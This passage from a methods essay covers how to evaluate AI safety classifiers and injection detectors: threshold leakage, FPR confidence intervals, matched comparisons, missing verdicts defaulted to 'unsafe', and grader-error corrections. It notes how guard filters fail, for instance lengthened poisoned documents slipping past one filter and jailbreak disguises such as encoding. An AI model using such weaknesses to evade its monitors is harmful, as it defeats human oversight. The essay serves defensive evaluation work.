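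With 12,111 prompts, the leak inflates the results only slightly. A threshold that produces 33 false alarms among 3,300 safe prompts has a true FPR of about 1% on average, and usually between 0.7% and 1.4%. If the true FPR were 1.4%, restoring it to 1% would lower recall by about 0.4 points at the average slope between the two operating points, and probably somewhat more, since the ROC curve tends to be steeper at low FPRs. The random error in F1 is about a quarter of a point either way, and choosing a single global threshold should inflate F1 by less than that. The detector is a cascade whose search covers combinations of thresholds, so chance can inflate its score slightly more. With 120 prompts, the same leak could add several points.

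The median threshold also leaks information, though even less. Each prompt has a 15% chance of being in the inner validation set for each of the other four folds, so about 48% of the prompts helped choose at least one of the five thresholds whose median was later applied to them. This can hardly have affected F1, which is almost the same at any threshold between 0.20 and 0.65.

Near-duplicates are a more serious concern because their effect does not shrink as the dataset grows. Goehausen and Sousa's main results come from folds drawn prompt by prompt, so one wording of an attack could be in the training data and another in the test fold. They also ran a version with near-duplicates grouped and propose the difference in F1 as a measure of leakage, but the text does not give its value. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the attacks had a near-duplicate in training and the detector would otherwise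 have missed 5% of those, its recall would be half a percentage point too high, which is almost half of the 1.1% of attacks it misses at the looser threshold.

One of the paper's safeguards cannot detect this problem. Goehausen and Sousa shuffled the labels, compared them with the detector's existing predictions, and took the chance-level result as evidence against leakage. But shuffled labels are unrelated to any set of predictions, so a detector that had memorised every test prompt would also score at chance. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels would be a real test. They say their software supports this, but their routine check leaves it out.

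### How many safe prompts an FPR claim needs

A measured FPR of 1% can be based on very little data. Two false alarms among 200 safe prompts give exactly 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. A true rate near the bottom of that range would be acceptable for almost any product, while one near the top could make this product unusable. The table gives exact binomial intervals for the same observed rate at four sample sizes.

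| Safe prompts | False alarms | Observed FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Cognetti and Krishnamachari use Wilson intervals, an approximation that also works for small counts. For 2 in 200, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 3.6%. Either method is fine, and both are better than the textbook "plus or minus two standard errors", which would put the lower end below zero here.

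Evaluators can also calculate how many safe prompts they need to support a claim. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, they need at least 299 safe prompts with no false alarms, or about 630 with two. To show that it is below 0.1%, as commercial vendors sometimes advertise, they need about 3,000 with no false alarms. Attacks in the test set don't count towards these totals, because the FPR is measured only on safe prompts.

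These intervals assume that the evaluators chose the threshold on other data and that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one harmless question are closer to one observation than to ten. The intervals also apply only to the kind of safe prompt in the test. At the threshold that keeps Gate's pooled FPR at 1.0%, the detector flagged 2.7% of the 339 prompts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts designed to resemble injections. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1.2% to 5.0%, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess over 1.0%. A classifier can meet a cap on the pooled rate while exceeding it on difficult prompts, if its rate on easy prompts is low enough, and only a breakdown by source reveals this.

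### Comparing classifiers at the same FPR

Two classifiers with different FPRs are hard to compare on recall or F1, because changing a classifier's threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In a matched-FPR comparison, evaluators adjust one classifier's threshold until its FPR equals the other's. To do this properly, they match the FPRs on validation data, freeze both thresholds, and report each classifier's recall and FPR on the test set, where the FPRs will no longer be exactly equal.

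Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's threshold to match its competitors' published FPRs, using the same prompts on which they then scored it. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping" and slightly inflates Gate's F1. On ILION-Bench, a dataset of 400 prompts, it probably adds about one point to F1. If half of those prompts are safe, matching an FPR of 7.9% puts the threshold just below the sixteenth-highest safe score, and by chance the true FPR at that threshold may be about 2 points higher or lower.

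Retuning for each dataset has a much larger effect. Gate's F1 on ILION-Bench is 74.6% at the global threshold and 83.6% at the matched one. On BIPIA, which has 125 prompts, its F1 rises from 80.2% to 91.9%, moving Gate from 7.8 points behind the best competitor to 3.9 points ahead. The higher scores require a separate threshold for each dataset, which Goehausen and Sousa set out to avoid, although matching can be a fair way to compare two ROC curves.

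The main table also shows these rows selectively. Except for Lakera Guard, a commercial product with its own column, it includes a matched comparison with a competitor only if retuning raises Gate's score. Three of the 15 datasets have one. This rule can also change which competitor Gate is compared with. On the deepset dataset, Gate leads the best competitor by 2.8 points at the global threshold, but the matched row shows a 30.2-point lead over Vigil, a much weaker system. Readers can't calculate a correction because the number of omitted rows is unknown. The paper's rankings, which place Gate first on 8 datasets, second on 3 and third on 1, are safer to cite because they use the global threshold throughout.

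A confidence interval can mislead in such comparisons as well. Lakera Guard's published F1 of 80.9% on ILION-Bench comes from 380 prompts. Goehausen and Sousa drew many subsamples of 380 from their own 400 prompts, obtained an interval of 83.7% to 85.4% for Gate, and treated competitors outside it as clearly different. But each subsample contains 95% of the same prompts, so the scores can hardly differ. An interval that reflects the uncertainty from having only 400 prompts is over four times as wide, roughly 81% to 88%, and Lakera Guard's score has sampling error too.

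When evaluators can run both classifiers themselves, they should give each the same validation data, the same objective and a similar number of settings to try. Cognetti and Krishnamachari show how much this matters by comparing a simple filter, which blocks a prompt if Jev's score is high enough, with a tiered version that also checks the LLM's response when the score is intermediate. At its original settings, the tiered version refused 4.0% of safe prompts and let through answers to 5.6% of harmful ones, compared with 10.8% and 2.4% for the simple filter. The tiered version looks like a reasonable trade for anyone who wants fewer refusals.

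But when they retuned the simple filter to the same 4.0% refusal rate, it answered only 4.6% of the harmful prompts, which is better than the tiered version. Retuning the tiered version's three thresholds lowered the share of harmful prompts it answered to 3.9%. This advantage was only 5 prompts out of 720, measured on the same data used to choose the thresholds, and the simple filter had only one setting to adjust. The two had identical results on held-out data, and the tuning had switched off the tiered version's response check.

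Evaluators should report an outside classifier's results at both the default and the tuned threshold, because results at the default alone can badly understate its performance, as *SEA-SafeguardBench* found for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3.

Some classifiers offer no threshold to tune. If evaluators can see the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe", they can recover a score from them, as *TWGuard* does. Many commercial services return only the verdict and so have a single operating point. For these, evaluators should report recall and FPR with confidence intervals and leave out AUROC. They can still compare such a service with a tunable classifier by setting the tunable classifier's threshold to match the service's FPR on validation data.

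An LLM asked to rate danger from 0 to 100 may use only a handful of those numbers, which leaves few distinct thresholds to choose from. Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting the number of distinct scores beside any result that depends on a threshold. In 12 of their 26 test conditions, three different rules for setting the threshold led to exactly the same decisions, so those conditions cannot show that one rule is better than another. The rules agreed partly because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1.

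### Why a good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold

AUROC averages recall over every possible FPR, most of which don't matter to an operator. FPRs below 1% make up one hundredth of that range, so a classifier that caught nothing at those FPRs and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared four safety classifiers on 670 harmful and 750 safe prompts:

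| Classifier | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma misses about 70% of the harmful prompts at a 1% FPR, despite an AUROC of 0.939. The recall figures are imprecise because they come from the test curve itself, where 1% of the safe prompts is only seven or eight, but differences of this size would remain even if the errors were much larger. Recall also depends on the choice of safe prompts. When the only safe prompts were the deliberately confusing ones from the XSTest benchmark, ShieldGemma's recall was between 14.5% and 30.5%, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting recall at the lowest FPR that the safe prompts can support, and stating which safe prompts were used.

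Recall at a fixed FPR still depends on the threshold being set correctly. One of the filters Kumar and Sahaym tested, which they had trained themselves, caught every planted document in its original medical test set. When they lengthened the planted documents to match ordinary ones, the filter missed 98.6% of them at its deployed threshold. Its AUROC on the lengthened documents was 0.953, which by itself would suggest that the filter still worked.

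The filter had learned to give short documents higher scores. Lengthening the planted documents pushed nearly all of their scores below the threshold, but most still scored above the legitimate documents, and AUROC depends only on that order. With the threshold reset to give a 5% FPR, the filter missed 32.1% of the planted documents. Resetting the threshold would therefore have restored much of the filter's performance, but it requires examples of the changed documents, which an operator may not have until after the attack. In other tests, AUROC fell to about 0.5, which means the scores ranked planted documents above legitimate ones about as often as chance would, so a new threshold would not have helped.

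Kumar and Sahaym draw no conclusions about defences from their own filter, and a different model trained on the same features did not fail on the lengthened documents. The two kinds of failure need different fixes, and an evaluation that reports AUROC without the error rates at the deployed threshold can miss the kind that new settings would fix. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of such filters and found that 12 give no FPR at the threshold in use.

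### Plotting results at thresholds chosen in advance

Reading a result off a ROC curve means choosing the threshold on the test data. Bengio, Mariéthoz and Keller (2005), in *The Expected Performance Curve*, proposed a plot that avoids this. To make one for a safety classifier with an FPR cap, evaluators take a series of target FPRs, say from 0.1% to 10%. For each target, they find the threshold whose FPR on the validation set is closest to it, apply that threshold to the test set, and plot the resulting recall against the target. A second line, showing the FPR on the test set, shows how far each target was missed. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's held-out result would be one point on that second line, with a target FPR of 10% and a measured FPR of 14%.

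The horizontal axis can also show the weight given to false positives relative to misses. In one version, Bengio and colleagues vary a weight α between 0 and 1, choose the threshold that minimises α × FPR + (1 − α) × (1 − recall) on the validation set, and plot the average of the two error rates on the test set. Readers who disagree about how bad a miss is can then each look up the result at the weight they would have chosen.

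Choosing thresholds on validation data can reverse a comparison based on ROC curves. Bengio and colleagues compared two models on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether a speaker is who they claim to be. One model's ROC curve looked better throughout, but when they chose both thresholds on separate validation data, the other model made fewer errors on average. Its threshold had carried over better to the test set, which a ROC curve does not show.

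The method needs a separate validation set, or cross-validation where data are scarce. Bengio and colleagues add confidence bands by resampling the test items with replacement thousands of times and recalculating the result at the same threshold. To compare two classifiers, they resample both sets of verdicts together and check whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero. Because the threshold stays fixed, the bands leave out the uncertainty from choosing it. Evaluators with a small validation set can include that uncertainty by also resampling the validation items and choosing the threshold again each time.

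## When a verdict is missing: errors counted as "unsafe"

In a large evaluation, some items never get a verdict. A request times out, a text is too long for the model, or the provider's own filter blocks it. Sometimes the model does answer, but the program that reads the answer can't find "safe" or "unsafe" in it. Evaluators have to decide how to count these failures, but often their code already records them as "unsafe" by default.

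The effect of counting errors as "unsafe" depends on which model failed. If the classifier under test failed, this default raises both its recall and its false-positive rate. If the grader that writes the reference labels failed, the default changes which answers count as correct. If a grader checking a protected LLM's outputs failed, the default can make technical errors look like harms that the classifier prevented.

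### Why code blocks on failure

A deployed filter has to handle every request, even when its classifier fails to give a verdict. Many filters block the request in that case, which engineers call failing closed. If they let it through, attackers could get past the filter by making the classifier time out or produce gibberish.

Blocking a request that has no verdict can do more harm than allowing it. The rule for setting thresholds by the relative harm of each error applies here too, with the share of unsafe items among the failures as the probability. If failures occur at random in traffic that is 1% unsafe, blocking is the better policy only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the failures come from attacks, a miss only has to be as bad as a false alarm. An operator can also retry the request or send it to a second classifier before blocking it.

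Using the same code to measure the classifier can inflate its recall. A function that can return only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot record a failure, so a timeout looks the same in the results file as a verdict from the classifier. Some parsers treat anything other than the exact word "safe" as unsafe, so an extra full stop or asterisk can turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one. A system can therefore block a prompt without its classifier having recognised the danger. If the classifier's server were switched off for the whole evaluation, the classifier would still score 100% recall under this rule.

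### When the classifier under test fails

Suppose a share e of the items fail at random and the code counts every failure as "unsafe". With r and f as the classifier's recall and FPR on the items it answers,

observed recall = (1 − e)r + e

observed FPR = (1 − e)f + e.

Counting errors as "unsafe" raises recall by e(1 − r), where e is the failure rate and r is the original recall, so classifiers with the lowest recall gain the most. With 20% failures, a classifier with a recall of 30% appears to have 44%. The constructed classifier at its strict threshold goes from 80% to 84% recall while its FPR goes from 5% to 24%, so a paper that reports only recall would show an improvement.

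AUROC falls instead if the code gives every failed item the highest possible score. It becomes a weighted average of the true value and 0.5, with the true value weighted by (1 − e)². For the constructed classifier, 20% failures would lower it from 0.91 to 0.76.

F1 can move either way. Let TP, FP and FN be the counts on the answered items, and let D = 2TP + FP + FN, so that F1 on those items is 2TP/D. Suppose m further items failed, and a share p of them are unsafe. Counting them all as "unsafe" adds pm true positives, (1 − p)m false positives and no false negatives, which gives

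F1 = (2TP + 2pm) / (D + (1 + p)m).

Adding the numerators and the denominators of two fractions gives a value between the two. Here the fractions are 2TP/D, which is F1 on the answered items, and 2pm/((1 + p)m) = 2p/(1 + p), which is F1 on the failed items when all of them are labeled unsafe, as the default does. The default therefore raises F1 exactly when 2p/(1 + p) is greater than F1 on the answered items.

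When 20% of verdicts at the strict threshold fail at random and are counted as "unsafe", F1 on the mixed set falls from 83.5% to 70.0%, because labeling every input unsafe scores only 46.2% there. On the attack-heavy set, labeling every input unsafe scores 94.7%, so the same failures raise F1 from 88.6% to 90.0%, and the unreliable classifier would beat an otherwise identical one that always answered.

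The effect on the score depends on the share of unsafe items among the failures, which can be much higher than in the dataset. For instance, a provider's filter is more likely to reject harmful prompts than harmless ones. Suppose 120 prompts in the mixed set fail, and 100 of them are unsafe. F1 on the remaining 880 is 81.2%. Counting the failures as "unsafe" raises it to 84.7%, which is higher than the classifier would score if it answered every prompt. Recall rises to 86.7% and the FPR to only 7.7%, so the results table would look ordinary.

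### Failed and undecided verdicts in published tests

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety classifiers, which they call judges, on responses that four LLMs gave to risky Chinese queries. Their main comparison uses 35,043 responses to queries disguised in one of 21 ways, such as encoding or role-play, after removing 465 whose reference label was "disputed". Four classifiers gave a usable verdict on every response. For the other three, they excluded the failed verdicts instead of forcing them into a category, and reported how many responses remained.

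NeMo Guard failed to return a verdict most often, on 594 responses (1.7%). Its published recall, FPR and precision imply that about 180 of those responses were unsafe, so it failed on roughly 2.6% of the unsafe responses and 1.5% of the safe ones. Its F1 on the remaining responses was 34.6%. Counting failures as "unsafe" raises an F1 that low whenever more than about 21% of the failures are unsafe. Here about 30% were, so NeMo Guard's F1 would have risen to about 35.4%.

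Qwen3Guard always answered, but sometimes with its third label, "controversial", which Yang and colleagues record as "disputed". They publish results with it counted either way:

| Treatment of Qwen3Guard's "disputed" verdicts | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 45.40% | 6.81% | 62.62% | 52.64% |
| Counted as unsafe | 60.17% | 14.93% | 50.32% | 54.81% |

A third option would have been to exclude the disputed verdicts. The published rates imply that there were about 3,300, with 31% on unsafe responses, and that F1 on the remaining responses would be about 57.6%. Of the three options, exclusion would have made the classifier look best, because it removes items that are hard for the classifier. Excluding real failures can inflate results in the same way. If a classifier times out on long, obfuscated prompts that it would have missed anyway, its recall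 on the prompts it answered is too high.

Some evaluators keep failures in the denominator and count them as errors. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model for agents that operate a computer. Its parser classes each output as safe, unsafe or malformed. On a test of 6,400 queries, half of them unsafe, the paper reports that 99.89% of the outputs were readable, which leaves seven that were not. The model flagged 108 safe queries and passed 596 unsafe ones. Adding the seven unreadable outputs gives 711 errors, which matches the reported accuracy of 88.89%. So few failures could change recall or the FPR by at most about 0.2 points, however the evaluators counted them.

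Another of their results suggests a far higher failure rate. They tested a competing guard, AgentDoG1.5-4B, on recorded sessions of four computer-use agents, with 100 safe and 100 unsafe sessions for each. For one agent, the guard had an accuracy of 19% and a precision, averaged over the two classes, of 74.8%. That combination is impossible if every session received a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", because 19% accuracy on balanced data would then mean a precision below 50% in both classes.

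The likeliest explanation is that the guard often gave no readable verdict, and that these sessions counted against its accuracy but not its precision. It would then have answered only about a quarter of them. If the failures fell evenly on the two classes, counting them as "unsafe" would have changed its recall from 19% to about 94%. Neither figure says much about its judgement. The comparison with HazardAuditor, which had 94% accuracy on the same sessions, may largely reflect which model produced output that the parser could read. (HazardAuditor's training penalised malformed output.)

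### When the grader that writes the reference labels fails

If a grader fails and the code records "unsafe" as the correct answer, some safe items end up in the unsafe group. A good classifier passes most of them, and the evaluation counts each of those correct decisions as a miss. Let w be the share of the unsafe group that is really safe, and g the share of those mislabelled items that the classifier flags. Then

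measured recall = (1 − w)r + wg.

Measured recall falls whenever g is lower than r, which is usual, because a useful classifier flags safe items less often than unsafe ones.

Suppose the grader fails at random on 20% of the mixed set. Of those 200 prompts, 60 are unsafe, so the default happens to label them correctly. The other 140 are safe but get labelled unsafe. The unsafe group grows from 300 to 440, and the strict threshold flags 247 of these, made up of the original 240 and 7 of the mislabelled prompts. Measured recall drops from 80% to 56%, although the classifier has not changed. The FPR stays at 5% because the remaining safe prompts are a random sample of the original ones.

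This error makes the classifier look worse, so developers have a reason to look for it. They have less reason to look when the classifier and the grader fail on the same items and the code for both defaults to "unsafe", because each shared failure then counts as a true positive. The two can fail together if both reject text above a certain length, or if both run on a service whose filter blocks the same prompts.

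Suppose instead that neither model can read the same 200 prompts. The evaluation now counts all 200 as unsafe prompts that the classifier caught. The classifier also catches 192 of the 240 unsafe prompts that both models could read, so its measured recall is 392/440, or 89%. The FPR is still 5%, and F1 rises from 83.5% to 91.2%. The FPR jumps when only the classifier fails, but with shared failures recall, FPR and F1 all look good. Only a log of the failures would show that a fifth of the verdicts are missing.

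Leaving out items without a usable reference label avoids these errors but changes the test. Of the 465 disputed labels that Yang and colleagues set aside, 365 came from two of the 21 disguises, both of which use encoded text, so encoded responses are underrepresented in the results. Labelling those items "unsafe" instead would have made the results less certain. If Qwen3Guard's disputed verdicts are counted as safe, its recall could then have been anywhere from about 42.6% to 48.8%, depending on how many of the 465 it flagged.

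### When the grader that judges a protected system fails

Some evaluations test the whole system instead of the classifier's verdicts. Evaluators run an LLM on the same prompts with and without the classifier, and a grader counts the harmful outputs. In a hypothetical example, the grader finds 100 harmful outputs without the classifier and fails to return a verdict on 100 others. With the classifier, it finds 20 and fails to return a verdict on 10. The number of confirmed harmful outputs falls by 80. But if the code counts grader errors as unsafe, the total falls from 200 to 30, and the classifier appears to have prevented 170 harmful outputs.

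The other 90 are grader errors that no longer occurred with the classifier. Errors are likely to drop like this even if the classifier stops no additional harm, because a blocked request usually produces the same short refusal message, which is easy to grade. An unprotected LLM produces longer and stranger text, some of it harmful enough for the grader's provider to reject. Some of the 90 may therefore have been real harms, so 80 may be wrong too. The counts only show that the classifier prevented between 70 and 180 harmful outputs. The lower figure is correct if all 100 errors without the classifier were on harmless outputs and all 10 with it were on harmful ones, and the higher figure is correct if the opposite is true.

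In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sends each prompt to an LLM up to 100 times, and a second LLM grades every response. If the grading call fails or returns no readable label, the code records "unknown" and counts it as a safety failure. Broadwater reports that this happened in none of 72,620 gradings, so the rule did not affect the results.

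Before treating a verdict as missing, Broadwater's code searches the answer for one of the allowed labels. Such a search can turn a failure into a wrong verdict, because a search for "harmful" also matches "not harmful". Evaluators should count verdicts recovered this way separately and read some of them.

A related choice did affect the study's results. Its main definition of a safety failure includes responses the grader labelled "gibberish", a category that covers some cut-off sentences. Without gibberish, GPT-OSS-20B fails on 1.7% of responses and Gemma 3N on 19.5%, about 11 times as often. With gibberish, GPT-OSS-20B's rate rises to 7.8% and Gemma's stays the same, so the ratio falls to 2.5. Broadwater reports results under both definitions. Incoherent answers are a defect, but a reader who saw only the broader rate would assume that most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were unsafe answers,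 when most were gibberish.

Errors can also make an LLM look safer if the headline figure is the share of prompts it refuses. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scored 22 LLMs this way on prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Refusal rates ranged from 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 15% for DBRX Instruct. Suppose a provider's filter returned an error on 10% of prompts and the evaluators scored each error as a refusal. A model that refused 15% of the other prompts would score 23.5%, and one that refused 89% would score 90.1%. Such a score describes what users of that service can obtain rather than the model itself, which another provider may offer without the filter.

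Yang and colleagues made a similar choice when they labelled empty responses safe, because an empty response gives no harmful help. Only three of the 37,660 responses were empty, too few to matter.

### How to count and report failures

The code should return a third outcome, "failed", whenever it has no usable verdict. Evaluators should log the cause, keep the raw output, and decide afterwards how to score the failure. Yang and colleagues publish each classifier's raw output beside the label they derived from it, and mark whether the conversion worked. For example, PolyGuard flagged more than 98% of the safe responses to three kinds of role-play prompt. A hidden default to "unsafe" would produce the same pattern, but readers can check the raw outputs to rule that out.

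Missing verdicts can often be prevented once their cause is known. Li and Liu (2026) tested eleven models that read both images and text in *EviSafe*. They gave most of the models 512 tokens for an ordinary response but allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 4,096, because its hidden reasoning counts towards the limit and could otherwise leave the response empty. They acknowledge that this makes the test conditions less uniform, but it avoids scoring a model on answers it had no room to write.

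Retries help with temporary problems such as timeouts and rate limits. They rarely help if the text is too long or a filter has rejected it, and a model that always picks its most probable next word will usually repeat the same unreadable answer. Li and Liu reran temporary failures once and did not repeatedly retry permanent ones. Evaluators should set the retry limit in advance and apply it to every classifier, since a classifier that gets five attempts at a readable answer has an advantage over one that gets a single attempt.

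Evaluations should report failure rates separately for safe and unsafe items, because an overall rate can hide a difference between the two. In the earlier example with 120 failures, the classifier failed on 12% of all prompts, but on a third of the unsafe ones and only 3% of the safe ones.

The next step is to calculate the results in the best and worst cases for the missing verdicts. In the best case, the classifier would have flagged every unsafe item it failed on and passed every safe one. In the worst case, it would have done the reverse. The table shows both cases for the constructed classifier at its strict threshold, with 20% random failures.

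| Treatment of failures | Recall | FPR | F1, mixed set | F1, attack-heavy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 80% | 5% | 83.5% | 88.6% |
| Counted as unsafe | 84% | 24% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Counted as safe | 64% | 4% | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| Best case | 84% | 4% | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| Worst case | 64% | 24% | 58.2% | 76.8% |

Counting failures as "unsafe" combines the best case for recall with the worst case for the FPR. The gap between the best and worst recall equals the failure rate on unsafe items, and the gap for the FPR equals the failure rate on safe items. Small failure rates matter most when the claimed FPR is very low. If a classifier has an FPR of 1% on the safe prompts it answers and fails on another 1% of safe prompts, its FPR over all safe prompts could be almost 2%.

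These bounds also show whether failures could reverse a ranking. NeMo Guard had an F1 of 34.6% and WildGuard 34.1% on the responses for which they returned a verdict. Depending on whether their failures are assigned in the worst or best way, NeMo Guard's F1 ranges from about 32.7% to 36.8%, and WildGuard's from about 33.7% to 34.6%. These ranges overlap, so the published results do not show which is better by this measure, even before accounting for sampling error.

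A ranking can also stay the same when much more data is missing. Li and Liu had 1,181 scenarios, of which 849 called for a warning or a refusal. They scored a scenario for a model only if the model had produced every required response, and they kept the unresolved failures in separate files. The number of scored scenarios ranged from 1,032 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,180 for one of the Qwen models.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of unsafe compliance, 20.7%, but was missing 125 scenarios. The next-lowest rate was 32.0%. Claude would lose first place only if it had complied unsafely in practically all of the missing scenarios, since complying in all of them would put its rate at 32.4%. Gemini's rate was 54.0%, but depending on the outcomes of its 149 missing scenarios, it could be anywhere from 44.5% to 62.1%, so its rank among the models in the middle is uncertain. Li and Liu say that the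 missing data could introduce small biases into the comparison.

When the grader fails, people can label the items by hand, which gives a more precise result than bounds. The constructed comparison had only 110 failed gradings, few enough to read in full. With thousands, evaluators could label a random sample from each version of the system to estimate how many were harmful. Hand labels cannot replace a missing verdict from the classifier under test, because knowing whether a prompt is unsafe doesn't reveal what the classifier would have answered.

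Operators also need an "as deployed" score, which counts what the whole system does with each request. If the system blocks requests when the classifier returns no verdict, a blocked safe prompt counts as a false alarm and a blocked unsafe prompt counts as a successful block. Evaluators should report this score separately, alongside the classifier's results on the items it answered, and calculate it using the real system's time limit, retry rule and fallback. Failure rates from an evaluation may not match those in deployment, because evaluators often send thousands of requests at once and hit rate limits that ordinary traffic would not reach.

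The two scores can lead to different decisions. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1% on the prompts it answers, but fails on 2% of all requests in use. If the system blocks failed requests, it stops 80.4% of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocks 3.0% of safe ones. Two thirds of those false alarms come from failures, which raising the threshold would hardly reduce. If the system lets failed requests through, it wrongly blocks just under 1% of safe prompts and stops 78.4% of unsafe ones, as long as attackers have not learned how to make the classifier fail.

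## When the grader answers wrongly: mistaken labels used as truth

A grader can label a harmless text "unsafe" or a harmful one "safe". Evaluators can see a missing verdict in the logs, but they can find a wrong one only by comparing the grader's labels with labels from people. Published comparisons show that the errors can be large.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measured the errors of its own grader. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight LLMs on 264 harmful prompts, both as written and disguised with eleven jailbreak techniques. An ensemble of LLMs graded the responses. Compared with human labels, the ensemble judged 16.4% of the unsafe responses safe and 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe. It had the best balance between these errors of the ensembles the team tried, and they had tuned it to keep missed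 harms rare, which tends to increase false alarms.

### What grader errors do to an unsafe rate

Let π be the true share of responses that are unsafe. The grader flags a share of the unsafe responses equal to its recall and a share of the safe ones equal to its FPR, so the unsafe rate it reports is

q = recall × π + FPR × (1 − π).

The MLCommons grader has a recall of 83.6% and a false positive rate of 37.9%. If 10% of responses are unsafe, it flags 42.5% of all responses (8.4% correctly and 34.1% wrongly), so four in five flagged responses are harmless. It overstates the unsafe rate whenever the true rate is below about 70%, because below that its false alarms outnumber its misses.

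Solving the equation for π gives a correction:

π = (q − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM graders. In the example, it turns the reported 42.5% back into 10%.

The formula works only if the grader flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. The closer the recall is to the FPR, the more the division magnifies errors in the inputs. For the MLCommons grader, each point of error in the estimated FPR moves a corrected rate of 10% by about two points. If evaluators measured that FPR on 200 safe responses, sampling error alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from below zero to about 23%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of AI and human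 peer reviews, accounts for this uncertainty by redrawing the grader's recall and specificity 10,000 times, applying the formula each time, and reporting the middle 95% of the results.

The correction also requires the grader's error rates on the human-labelled sample to hold for the responses being corrected, which they cannot in the MLCommons benchmark. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even if every response were safe. The benchmark's reported unsafe rates are only 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, so the formula gives impossible corrected rates of −59% and −42%.

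The grader must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the human-labelled sample, which contained 859 responses from 12 LLMs to 15 prompts disguised with ten attacks. In the benchmark, it flagged at most 18.7% of safe responses under attack and at most 11.1% without. Perhaps the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to grade. If the grader also caught 83.6% of unsafe responses in the benchmark, the true unsafe rate under attack could be anything from zero to 22.3%. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates.

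The grader's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. Suppose two LLMs each give unsafe answers to 10% of prompts, and the grader catches 90% of those answers from both. One LLM refuses briefly, and the grader flags 2% of its safe responses. The other writes long educational answers, and the grader flags 18% of its safe responses. The reported unsafe rates are 10.8% and 25.2%. Correcting both with the average FPR of 10% gives 1% and 19%, which widens the gap from 14.4 to 18 percentage points even though the true rates are equal.

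In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people checked the grader, Llama Guard 3. Its rates were close to the human ones on most of the conditions they checked, but in one control condition it reported a 32.3% success rate for attacks, and the human rate was much lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested graders on 6,442 human-verified samples, warns that a new attack may appear stronger only because its outputs cause more false alarms.

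Evaluators can avoid relying on error rates measured on other systems by having people label a random sample of each system's own responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator of this kind. Its simplest version takes the share of the sample that people labelled unsafe, adds the share of all responses that the grader flagged, and subtracts the share of the sample that the grader flagged. If people label 10% of the sample unsafe, and the grader flags 26% of the sample and 25% of all responses, the estimate is 10% + 25% − 26% = 9%. This takes more labelling than reusing one set of error rates, but it does not require the grader's error rates to be the same for every LLM.

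### Whether relative grades cancel the error

Maple and colleagues argue that their grader is stable enough for relative grades. The benchmark divides each system's unsafe rate by a fixed reference system's rate. A ratio of at most 0.5 is graded "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". They say the division removes part of the error that all systems share, but not error that varies between systems or attacks.

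If the grader misses the same share of positives for two systems, both measured rates fall by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. But if it raises false alarms at the same rate for both, it adds a similar amount to each measured rate, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The table below uses invented figures for three systems, with a grader recall of 83.6% for each.

| True unsafe rate | Ratio and grade, perfect grader | Grader FPR 5% | Grader FPR 37.9% |
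|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20, Very Good | 0.51, Good | 0.91, Good |
| 10% (reference) | 1.00, Good | 1.00, Good | 1.00, Good |
| 40% | 4.00, Poor | 2.83, Fair | 1.32, Good |

At the FPR from the human-labelled sample, all three systems get the same grade, although one gives unsafe answers twenty times as often as another. Even an FPR of 5%, which is consistent with the benchmark's reported rates, moves the safest and the least safe systems one grade towards the middle. The systems are still ranked correctly, so relative grading preserves the ranking better than it preserves the grades. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a reported unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, so even a perfectly safe system would miss it if the grader's FPR were higher than that.

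The benchmark also reports a "resilience gap", the unsafe rate under attack minus the unsafe rate without attacks. Subtraction removes false alarms that are equally common in both conditions. But Maple and colleagues say that responses to disguised prompts are harder to grade, so the FPR may well be higher under attack. If 10% of responses were unsafe in both conditions, an FPR 8.4 points higher under attack would produce the whole reported gap of 7.6 points.

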